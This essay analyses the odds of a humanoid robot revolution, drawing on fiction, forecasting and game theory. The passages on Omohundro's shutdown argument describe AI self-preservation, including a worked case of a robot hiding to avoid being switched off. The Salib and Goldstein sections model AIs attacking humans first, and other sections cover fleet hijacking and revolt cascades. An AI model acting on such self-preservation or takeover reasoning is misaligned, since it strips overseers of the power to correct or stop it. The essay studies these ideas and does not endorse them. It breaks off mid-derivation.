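# The odds of a robot revolution: how likely humanoid robots are to challenge human political order

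## What would count as a robot revolution

A robot revolution is a hypothetical event in which humans lose political control of one or more states and humanoid robots play a necessary part in that loss. A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with a roughly human body plan. Playwrights and novelists have imagined machine uprisings for over a century, and scientists have predicted machine rule since at least the 1950s. Estimates of the likelihood differ widely, partly because forecasters have different events in mind.

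### From the stage to the forecast

The word "robot" and the robot uprising both come from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920 and published in English in 1923. It is about an island factory that makes artificial workers. Čapek's brother Josef coined their name from *robota*, Czech for drudgery or servitude, according to Seton Hill University's guide to the play. The robots are made of living tissue from vats, so they resemble today's humanoids only in shape and purpose. Each robot replaces two and a half workmen, and the price of one has fallen from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years.

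The uprising comes late in the story, after a long series of human decisions. American workmen smash the robots that compete with them, and other people give the robots firearms to use against the workmen. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. Human births stop, and universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. Dr. Gall, a scientist at the factory, secretly alters a few hundred robots to make them more human, and the ringleaders come from this group. Robots at Havre set up an organisation. Soon robots control the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and a manifesto orders them to kill all mankind and then return to work. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They win, but they cannot make more robots because the manager's wife has burned the formula. Čapek later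 objected to critics' attention to the machines, writing that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (Seton Hill University).

Thirty years after the play, the mathematician Alan Turing argued in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that people should expect machines to take control "at some stage", as Samuel Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, would not die, and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He did not say when or how they would take control.

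Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, came close to calling a robot revolution inevitable. His book *March of the Machines* (1997) was subtitled *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, and he summarised his case in *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He argued that humans dominate other species through intelligence, since many animals are stronger and faster, and that machines will become more intelligent than humans. He expected armies to let such machines control missiles and pilotless aircraft, and the side with the more intelligent system to win. Switching the machines off would not help, he argued, because a country that shut down its own defences would be open to attack, and the Internet was already too big and too heavily relied on to turn off. Warwick concluded that at some point in the "not too distant future",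 humans must be ready for a life of slavery.

The University of Illinois Press, on its page for the later paperback of Warwick's *March of the Machines*, advertises a threat that has moved from fiction into the real world. Salon (1999) introduced Warwick by describing the plot of *The Matrix*, in which computers farm humans for energy, and said he thought this was more than Hollywood fantasy.

A. M. Andrew reviewed a revised edition of the book for the journal *Kybernetes*. In his review, *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew (1999) observed that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it close to a tautology that the more intelligent party will dominate. He also thought Warwick had made the wrong comparison, because a breakaway faction of machines would face human brains working together with all the machines that had stayed loyal. On that comparison, a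 takeover "appears rather less likely". This is a good objection, though it depends on a large share of the machines staying loyal. Andrew also noted that Warwick uses "robot" and "machine" interchangeably and includes cruise missiles and the computer networks that trade on the stock market, so one of the best-known predictions of robot rule was not about humanoids in particular.

### Four pathways

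Humans could lose control in four ways, which differ mainly in who gives the orders.

In a *robot revolt*, robots act together against human authority without any human ordering them to. The uprising in Čapek's play is the standard case. It counts as a revolt even though Gall altered the robots' temperament, because he did not command them to rebel.

A *fleet hijacking* occurs when an outsider takes control of many robots through their software or network. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service steals the digital key a manufacturer uses to approve software updates. It then instructs every humanoid in a neighbouring country's ministries, ports and power stations to lock the doors and keep the staff out. The robots are following unauthorised instructions, without any malfunction or hostility of their own.

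In a *robot-backed coup*, people use robots that obey them to seize or keep power illegally. A president who loses an election might order a robot guard to clear the parliament building, an order that human soldiers could refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a newsletter summary by the research organisation Forethought, says that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. Machines loyal to one person would end that dependence. Forethought's full paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), adds that the leaders of an AI project could build military robots that are secretly loyal to them, while the state believes it commands the robots.

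*Gradual displacement* means that humans lose economic and political influence to machines step by step, without an uprising. This happens in *R.U.R.* in the years before the revolt, when robots take the jobs, people become "superfluous", and nobody has the courage to demand an end to robot production. A modern case might be a state that draws its taxes from robot-run factories and staffs its police and offices with robots. Its citizens could still vote, but the government would no longer need their labour, their taxes or their willingness to serve.

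| Pathway | Who decides | What the robots do | What humans lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot revolt | The robots | Act together against the people in charge | Command of the machines, then of the state |
| Fleet hijacking | An outsider with access to the software or network | Obey the intruder in place of their owners | Command of machines on which they rely |
| Robot-backed coup | A leader or a small group | Guard, arrest and fight on that group's orders | Lawful government, and the power to refuse to serve it |
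| Gradual displacement | Many firms, officials and voters, in small steps | Ordinary work, including the work of government | Bargaining power, until formal rights carry little weight |

The robot-backed coup fits the umbrella definition only if "humans" means the citizens and their lawful institutions, because the dictator who controls the robot army is also human. The coup counts here because those citizens and institutions have lost control. Forecasts of *AI takeover* would usually exclude it, because that term means AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs, with or without robot bodies.

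A revolt, a hijacking or a coup can also fail. A robot revolt that the army quickly puts down is still a revolt, but a revolt counts as a revolution only if humans lose control of a state.

### Hard cases

In Čapek's play, a robot occasionally stops work, throws down whatever it is holding, and stands still, gnashing its teeth. The factory's psychologist calls this "Robot's Cramp" and blames a breakdown in the mechanism, while a visitor from the Humanity League suspects "a sort of revolt". The definitions apply whether or not the robot has a soul. One machine stopping alone is at most a defect or a single act of disobedience. Ten thousand machines that stopped together and resisted being restarted would meet the definition of a robot revolt, but there would be no revolution if the government went on governing. Later in the play, a robot named Radius tells his owners that he wants to be "master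 over people". That is a political aim, but at that point he is acting alone.

A malfunction that injures a crowd is an accident, however many people it hurts. A shared fault is harder to classify. If one bad update makes every robot of a certain model shove people aside, the robots will look coordinated even though each is repeating the same error. The test should be how they respond to correction. A fault ends when technicians cut the power or reverse the update, but robots that work together to prevent this are acting against human authority, whether or not they have anything like anger.

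A hacker who stops a city's robots for a day has carried out a fleet hijacking, since disabling machines is a way of controlling them. This is sabotage rather than revolution, because the same government remains in power. It could count as a revolution if the city's hospitals, police and water supply all depended on those robots and the hacker used the stoppage to dictate terms to the government. Warwick had this kind of dependence in mind when he doubted that anyone could switch off the Internet.

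If an AI came to rule through money, messages and persuasion alone, that would be an AI takeover but not a robot revolution. Writers have long disagreed about whether this is possible. Turing's imagined machine has no hands or feet and communicates by typewriter, yet he expected machines like it to take control. Warwick thought that networks that could not physically affect the world would be limited to running banks, stock exchanges and trade. Andrew, summarising the book, reported that the greatest threat might come from such trading systems, because they pursue goals too fast for humans to check them. If AI systems can rule without bodies, an AI takeover could be likely even if a robot revolution is unlikely.

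A revolution is an event, so robots that outnumber people but still obey them would not count as one. In the first act of *R.U.R.*, a handful of managers live among a hundred thousand robots and are in charge. Large numbers do make the other pathways more dangerous, because an intruder or a would-be dictator would have more robots to command and would depend less on the public's cooperation.

### Why the human shape matters only in part

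The main reason to treat humanoids separately from other robots is their versatility. A humanoid can use stairs, doors, driver's seats, tools and rifles designed for human bodies, so an owner can put one to work without rebuilding the workplace. The robots in the play *R.U.R.* work as typists, bricklayers, street-sweepers, sailors and infantry. A machine sold to carry boxes could also stand guard at a ministry, so a population of household and factory robots might become a security force after a change of software.

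Other machines can also exert power, some of them better than humanoid robots. Warwick's own military example used missiles and pilotless fighter planes. Forethought lists autonomous weapons and drones alongside robots as possible replacements for human soldiers. A drone can watch or kill people from above, and software can freeze a bank account from another continent.

For this reason, the definition requires humanoids to be a *necessary* part of what happens, meaning that humans would not have lost control without them. If a general seizes the capital with fifty thousand drones and parades two hundred humanoids afterwards, the humanoids are not necessary. They would be necessary if the drones held the streets but only humanoids could search the buildings and run the power station. Many realistic cases would fall between these two, and honest judges could disagree about them.

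### What a probability forecast needs

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100 per cent for how likely someone thinks an event is. If a forecaster gives 5 per cent to each of many events, about one in twenty of them should happen. A single outcome seldom proves such a forecast wrong, so observers judge forecasters over many questions. This works only if each question specifies an event, a date and *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened.

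Warwick's publisher promised in 1997 that robots with the brain power of cats would exist within five years, and robots more intelligent than humans within ten to fifty. These claims have dates. They lack a test for the brain power of a cat, so in 2002 a believer and a sceptic could look at the same robot and each claim to have been right. A usable question about robots and political power might read:

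> Before 1 January 2051, will the lawful government of at least one UN member state lose control of its capital for 90 days in a row, when it would not have done so without humanoid robots?

The criteria would also have to specify who judges, what counts as a humanoid and what evidence shows that the robots were necessary. Ninety days is arbitrary, but it excludes the hacker's one-day stoppage. The wording would still miss some cases. A president who used robot guards to stay in office illegally would never lose the capital, so this coup would resolve as "no". Gradual displacement could also be completed while the lawful government stayed in place. People who trade on an online market about a robot uprising are therefore betting partly on how its rules are worded.

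The period a forecast covers matters as much as its wording. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a robot revolution were 0.1 per cent in every year. The chance of at least one would be about 2.5 per cent over 25 years and about 9.5 per cent over a century. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the annual risk and still give figures that differ by a factor of almost four, because they chose different periods.

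Many published figures are *conditional probabilities*, which give the chance of one event on the assumption that another has happened. To get the chance that both happen, one multiplies:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If someone put the chance of an AI takeover at 5 per cent, and the chance that humanoids would be necessary to it at 10 per cent (again, invented numbers), the chance of a takeover that depended on humanoids would be 0.5 per cent. Anyone who quoted the 5 per cent as the odds of a robot revolution would overstate that risk tenfold. The 0.5 per cent, however, leaves out coups in which humans stay in command of the robots.

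Forecasters who lack a theory of how an event comes about often start from a *base rate*, which is how often the event has happened in a *reference class*, the set of past cases they compare it to. The choice of class can determine the estimate for a robot revolution. A forecaster who counts robot soldiers as soldiers will start with a much higher number than one who counts them as machines, because soldiers have overthrown many governments and no robot has overthrown one.

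## Reasons machines might have to rebel, and whether they could act together

Like soldiers who overthrow a government, robots would need a motive and a way of acting together to revolt, since by definition no human would have ordered them to. Writers have proposed two motives. One is that robots would rebel against mistreatment, as oppressed workers do. The other is that a machine with almost any goal would try to stop people from switching it off.

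### The mistreatment argument

The philosopher Michael LaBossiere, in *Sci-Fi AI*, describes the motive familiar from fiction. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments will try to build robots as capable as people.
2. Robots that capable would have interests of their own, and would know it.
3. Their owners would override those interests, because the profit lies in owning workers and not having to pay them.
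4. Beings whose interests others constantly override will rebel when they can, as humans have.
5. The robots would therefore rebel if they could.

In support of step 3, LaBossiere observes that if robots received wages and time off, companies might as well employ humans. He makes an exception for work too dangerous for people, where even a paid robot would be worth having.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. A machine can lay bricks or plan a route without minding what happens to it. Even in *R.U.R.*, the robots who lead the revolt are ones that Dr. Gall had altered.

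The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argued that builders can avoid creating such interests. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she held that a robot can be a servant without being a person. People decide a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it learns. A robot can be frustrated only if someone gives it goals it cannot meet, and frustration can distress it only if someone programs it that way. It could instead treat a blocked goal as a planning problem. If a visitor kept hitting it, it could report the damage and avoid the visitor until its owner found out, without suffering.

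Bryson concluded that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson wrote, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." Bryson advised builders to back up a robot's memory off-site and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a burning building. Bryson also advised them to avoid the human shape where possible, which every maker of humanoids goes against.

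If builders succeed in this, the mistreatment argument fails at step 2, because a robot that works twenty hours a day has lost nothing it cares about. But LaBossiere worries that built-in docility could fail, or could make robots more resentful once they overcame it. The worry about resentment is weak, since a robot with no capacity for resentment can't build any up, but the worry about failure is reasonable. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, and Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably pursue the goals people want. Builders could therefore give robots interests by accident.

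Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have interests. Some think consciousness is enough, others require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and others tie an entity's welfare to whether it achieves its goals. On the last view, almost any goal-directed robot has interests that its owner can frustrate.

### The shutdown argument

The other motive requires no feelings at all. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless their designers take care. Applied to a robot that its owner might switch off, his reasoning is:

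1. The robot has a goal, and it chooses the action it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It understands that people can switch it off.
3. If they do, its goal will be less fully achieved.
4. It has some way to prevent this, at a smaller cost to its goal than the shutdown.
5. It will therefore try to prevent the shutdown, unless its designers have counteracted this tendency.

A robot that cleans hospital corridors would resist being switched off because it could not clean them while off. Staying on is an *instrumental goal*, one sought because it helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro's other examples include acquiring resources, improving oneself and protecting one's current goals from modification. The robot would expect dirtier corridors if technicians gave it a different goal, so it would have the same reason to resist reprogramming.

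A robot with a motive to rebel may not act on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cleaning robot can clean 50 more corridors today before its owner switches it off for good. If it hides instead, it cleans none today but has some chance of escaping and cleaning 1,000 later. Hiding serves its goal better only if that chance is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 1,000 is 50. A robot with a 1 per cent chance would keep cleaning. Its owner could not safely take this good behaviour as a sign of loyalty, because it would depend on the robot's chance of escape.

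Step 3 also depends on what replaces the robot. If the robot's goal is clean corridors and an identical robot takes over tomorrow, shutdown barely affects that goal. Bryson's advice to make robots replaceable therefore weakens this argument too. The advice does not help when the owner wants to replace the robot because it has the wrong goal, which is the case that worries Salib and Goldstein.

Researchers disagree about how many goals would give a machine reason to stay on and gain power. Omohundro accepted that there are exceptions, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Two philosophers have made broader criticisms. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to leave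 less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on the usual list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) criticises the mathematical theorems that other researchers cite as evidence that artificial agents will seek power. Keeping options open can also fall far short of disempowering humanity, as when a robot vacuum cleaner avoids getting stuck under a sofa.

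Defenders of the shutdown argument can reply that nobody will choose robots' goals at random. Customers will want robots that finish long jobs despite obstacles, and an owner reaching for the off switch is an obstacle. Gallow's results also give them some support, because an agent that preserves its desires will resist reprogramming, and a machine that is off has no later choices. But designers can also select for safety by giving robots short, limited tasks and training them to accept shutdown, and Omohundro's own claim applies only where nobody has counteracted the drives. The argument gives a good reason to expect some resistance from badly designed machines that plan far ahead, but a much weaker reason to expect them to try to overthrow a state.

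### Why each side might strike first

A robot that only avoids its technicians is no threat to a government, but Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, offer an explanation of how such a dispute could grow. They write about advanced AI systems, with or without bodies, that have what they call moderate power. People cannot reliably control such a system, but it would still risk a great deal in an all-out conflict.

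Under present law an AI system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it, and will want to if its goals differ even partly from the owner's. If the AI resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the owner's side. The AI therefore has reason to disable anyone who might intervene, including the government. A limited attack would be foolish because it would leave opponents able to hit back. Humans have the same reason not to disable the AI only temporarily. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

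Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

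The result depends on the assumed payoffs, especially the advantage given to attackers. If the attacker's losses reduced the payoff from a one-sided attack to 2,500, neither side would have a reason to break a peace worth 3,000 unless it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model shows how a first strike could be rational, but it can't be used to estimate the likelihood of one.

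### Rights as a way to keep the peace

One obvious remedy is a law against deleting AI systems, which would also answer the complaint about mistreatment. Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. In their example, humans still make the AIs work for them but treat them better, which gives the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to satisfy both sides. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, so together they need more than 4,000. The AIs might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that costs them money, particularly if humans expected the AIs to grow stronger and were tempted to strike early.

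Their preferred remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the courts might not survive an attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, each party gains by cheating. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets a payoff of 5, while honest trade gives each side 3. With a court, damages and legal costs reduce the cheat's payoff to 2, so the buyer does better by trading honestly. Property rights stop others from seizing what the AI has earned, and the right to sue stops them from forcing terms on the AI by threatening to destroy it.

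A payoff of 3 looks small beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue while an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. This holds only if the discounting is mild. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth

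3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

and this exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A player who discounts more steeply than that, or who sees more than about a 0.06 per cent chance at each trade that the other side will attack, would never earn enough from trade to give up the 5,000. Larger trades would relax this condition. Even when trade does pay better, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a player who expects an attack should still attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and argue that a law granting rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

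Trade also requires humans to have something to sell, though they need not be better than machines at anything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them die.

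Salib and Goldstein note that people's clearest remaining advantage is in physical work, such as folding laundry. A good humanoid could fold the laundry and maintain the servers. People would then still be useful for such work only if the robot's time, or the chips that run it, were more valuable elsewhere. Better humanoids could therefore weaken the incentive for peace even if they never disobeyed anyone.

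A more direct objection is that rights would let AIs grow rich enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein agree that this could happen if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared or needed humans. They would forbid AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also would not grant AIs rights to privacy or reproduction. These limits would have to work on systems that are assumed to be hard to control.

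The economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should judge future robots as they would judge a country to move to. Someone who has to move abroad, he wrote, looks for a place where they can prosper and where the law keeps theft and violence in check, and pays little attention to surveys of its people's values. He expected capable, law-abiding robots to make good trading partners whatever they wanted. Once robots far surpassed people, humans would be like retirees living off their property, and would be safe if the robots used the same law with humans as they used to keep the peace among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also by Hanson, attributed the fear of robots with different values to an inherited fear of strangers, which people have learned to manage through trade, contracts, law and treaties.

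One reader commented on the 2009 post that a law would have to prevent any single power from dominating, and asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a longer response on the forum LessWrong, partly sides with Hanson, because outsiders can check whether a company gave its staff toilet breaks much more easily than whether its decisions reflect good values, and the same would be true of AI. But if one AI soon controlled everything, its values would matter most, because nobody could enforce a rule against it.

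Hanson's retirees would also be in danger if robots respected property rights among themselves but excluded humans. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish origin even though this damaged Portugal's trade. Neither the merchants' usefulness nor Portugal's courts protected them. Contract and property rights would probably lower the risk of conflict with machines, but they would do little if the machines did not need human cooperation.

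### Who would go first

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. In human revolts this is exactly what cannot be taken for granted. The economist Gordon Tullock explained why in *The Paradox of Revolution* (1971). If a revolt brings better government, everyone benefits, including those who stayed at home. Only the rebels risk prison or death. A self-interested person will join only if

(change in the chance of success × value of success) + private rewards > private cost

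Suppose a successful revolution is worth $100,000 to each citizen, and one more rebel raises the chance of success by one in a million. By joining, a citizen then adds ten cents to their own expected benefit from the revolution. Almost any risk of arrest outweighs that, so a population could hate its government and still not rise. Tullock concluded that private rewards, such as a post in the new government, are a better explanation of why people rebel than the public benefit is.

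Robots might escape this paradox. If every robot in a fleet aims at the same state of the world, such as clean hospitals everywhere, each can treat its own destruction as a minor loss because the others can carry on. But robots with the same software can still have different aims. If each home robot's goal is to keep *its own* house tidy, every copy has a different goal. A robot that joined a revolt and lost would leave its house untidy, so it would have a reason to let the others take the risk.

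### Thresholds

People also watch one another before they act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

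Suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person would still act, but everyone else would need to see at least two rioters, so the riot would end with one participant. The change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. An observer who knew only how angry the crowd was on average could not have predicted which outcome would occur.

One hundred copies of the same robot model, with the same threshold and the same information, behave differently from either crowd. If the threshold is 0, they all act. If it is anything from 1 to 99 and the robots respond only to what they have seen, none of them acts, because each is waiting for another to start.

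| Group of 100 | Thresholds | How many act |
|---|---|---|
| Granovetter's crowd | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| The same crowd with one change | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 |
| Identical robots | All 0 | 100 |
| Identical robots | All 1 | 0 |
| Identical robots, one of them faulty | One at 0, the rest at 1 | 100 |

The robots might also act on predictions about each other. A robot that knows the others run the same software can expect them to do whatever it does. With a threshold of 50, all might then act because each expects the rest to act, or all might wait because each expects the rest to wait. A news report or an agreed date could move the whole group from one outcome to the other without the robots exchanging messages. Salib and Goldstein similarly say in a footnote that millions of copies with identical goals are best described as one decision-maker if they can coordinate.

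If each of 100 people had a 1 per cent chance of joining a rebellion, independently of the others, the chance that all would join is 0.01 to the power of 100, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But if 100 identical robots receive identical inputs, and their software has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes them rebel in that situation, the chance that all join is 1 per cent. An advantage of identical robots is that testing one gives information about the others, as long as the test resembles the situation in which they will have to decide.

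Robots in a real fleet would receive different inputs. One might be in a kitchen with its owner watching while another is alone in a warehouse at night. These differences make a simultaneous revolt less likely, but they also make it more likely that some robot acts first. If each of a million robots has a one-in-a-million chance per day of disobeying on its own, the chance that at least one does so on a given day is about 63 per cent. If all the others have a threshold of 1, meaning they will join after seeing a single rebel, and can see what that robot has done, it is enough to start a revolt. An intruder who hijacked a single machine could do the same. Cutting the links between robots would help, because a robot cannot count rebels it does not know about, but a false message that thousands have already joined could defeat this precaution.

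Separate ownership also makes it harder for robots to act together. Owners give their robots different tasks and permissions, and an owner who hears of trouble elsewhere can switch a robot off before it reaches its threshold for joining in. Nobody can do this to a member of a human crowd. Separate ownership is a weaker barrier if the robots learn of the trouble before their owners do, or if one manufacturer controls all the machines remotely.

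Differences between software versions can stop a revolt partway. Suppose that in a fleet of 100 robots, 10 run a version that rebels without waiting for others, 40 run one that joins once 10 robots have rebelled, and 50 run one that joins once 60 have. The first 10 bring in the next 40, but the revolt then stalls at 50, too few for the rest to join. If 10 robots had been moved from the third version to the second, the revolt would have reached 60 and the remaining 40 would have joined. A routine update could therefore turn a partial revolt into a total one, and the company that issued it might not know it had this effect.

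Whether the rebels would win depends partly on the machines that don't join them. Andrew's objection to Warwick relied on some machines staying loyal, but in a fleet of identical robots with a shared fault, there may be no loyal ones. Humans would then need enough allied robots from other makers, running different software, to affect the outcome.

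## What past revolts, coups and base rates can tell us

No robot revolution has happened, so forecasters who want a base rate have to take one from human history, most obviously from slave revolts, coups and mass campaigns against governments. A forecast has to multiply the chance that robots attempt a revolution by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The historical records are better evidence for the chance of success than for the chance of an attempt.

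### Slave revolts

Slave revolts are the most natural comparison for machines rising against their owners, but they are the hardest to calculate a base rate for, because historians have no worldwide list of them like the ones for coups.

Most known slave revolts failed. Spartacus and his followers beat several Roman armies before Rome destroyed them in 71 BC. Enslaved East Africans in southern Iraq rebelled in 869 and held out for fourteen years before the Abbasid caliphate defeated them. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, a French colony, achieved a rare lasting success. They rose in August 1791, and the colony declared its independence as Haiti in 1804. One such success among several hundred revolts would be a rate below 1 per cent, but nobody knows the true total. Revolts that owners crushed in a day often left no record, and frightened officials sometimes reported conspiracies that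 may never have existed.

Haiti's rebels had unusual advantages. They outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one, the French Revolution had divided their rulers, and Spain and Britain were at war with France. Yellow fever then killed much of the army Napoleon sent to retake the colony.

Like slaves, robots are legally property, and many would work in their owners' homes and handle dangerous tools. But they would not feel hunger or exhaustion, or remember a homeland, all of which gave enslaved people reasons to rebel. They would also have no kin. Kinship drew people into revolts, but it also held them back, because a master could sell or punish a rebel's family.

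Unlike slaves, robots can be copied, and their owners may be able to shut them down remotely. Anyone who controlled a factory could load a trained robot's software into a new body, whereas Haiti's rebels could not replace a dead general. A working shutdown system would make successful revolts rarer than they were among slaves. If the robots disabled it first, the history of slavery would be a poor guide to what followed.

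### Coups

Coups have succeeded much more often. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counts 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. The paper defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

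The researchers drew 1,259 alleged coups that needed checking from fourteen earlier lists and rejected more than 800 of them. They could not verify that anything had happened in 171 cases, and nobody had openly tried to take power in 167. They also removed 52 cases in which a leader already in office had seized extra powers, so their data would not include a president who used robot guards to stay in office illegally. The data would also exclude a foreign intelligence service that hijacked a fleet of robots, because the main plotters must come from inside the state.

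The success rate of coups depends on which cases are counted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. About 54 per cent of open attempts succeeded, but the rate falls to about 41 per cent if the conspiracies count as failures.

Even the lower figure may overstate a robot revolt's chances, because human plotters choose their moment. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success, since failure can mean prison, exile or death. Robots that all rebelled because of a shared fault would not have waited for good odds. The same paper counts 491 coup attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). That comes to about four attempts per hundred country-years, so attempts are rare, though about half succeed.

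Like soldiers, robot guards would have weapons, a chain of command and access to important buildings, but they would lack soldiers' grievances. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours in the capital, and the defence ministry then claimed to have regained control. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the lesson is that "those with power must keep their promises". Robots expect no pay or promotion, so a ruler could not provoke them by breaking promises of either.

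Robot soldiers would also differ from human ones in how the side they fight for is decided. Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, failed in his 1962 coup attempt because he could not win support throughout the military. A plotter who held the command codes for a robot army would not have to persuade each unit or fear that soldiers would refuse. The historical success rate of about half for coups could therefore be too low for a robot-backed coup, or too high if the lawful government held the codes and could switch the robots off.

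### Mass campaigns

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan originally studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) used a larger set of 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019, all aiming to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. Of these, 303 involved organised armed resistance and 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods.

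Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and about 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. Success generally means bringing down the government or winning independence within a year of the campaign's peak. Since 2010 the success rate has fallen to below 34 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and to 8 per cent for violent ones. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date the start of the decline in nonviolent success to 2001.

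Forecasts of an armed robot revolt should start from the success rate of violent campaigns, which is lower than that of nonviolent ones. Chenoweth attributes the success of nonviolent campaigns largely to their size and variety, which help them win over people on the government's side. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. Robots could match the size of such campaigns. The average campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, which would be 1.35 million robots in a country of 50 million people. But the police would have no relatives among the robots, and people might feel little sympathy for machines that threatened their jobs.

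Robots could win over other machines more easily, at least if the government's own robots ran the same software. They could also strike. Chenoweth argues that general strikes and mass disobedience disrupt a regime more than marches do, and a robot strike would be very disruptive in a country that depended on robots. Robots would have less reason to seek territorial independence, the other aim in Chenoweth's data, since they have no homeland to free.

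### The rule of succession

Forecasters can also start from the fact that an event has not happened yet, usually by applying Laplace's rule of succession. The rule divides time or experience into *trials*, each of which is one opportunity for the event to occur. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of occurring in every trial, and that before any trials take place, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

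After *n* trials without the event, the chance that the next trial will also pass without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it does, the chance for the following trial is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. The chance that *m* more trials will all pass without the event is the product of these fractions:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

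Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one event in the next *m* trials is whatever remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

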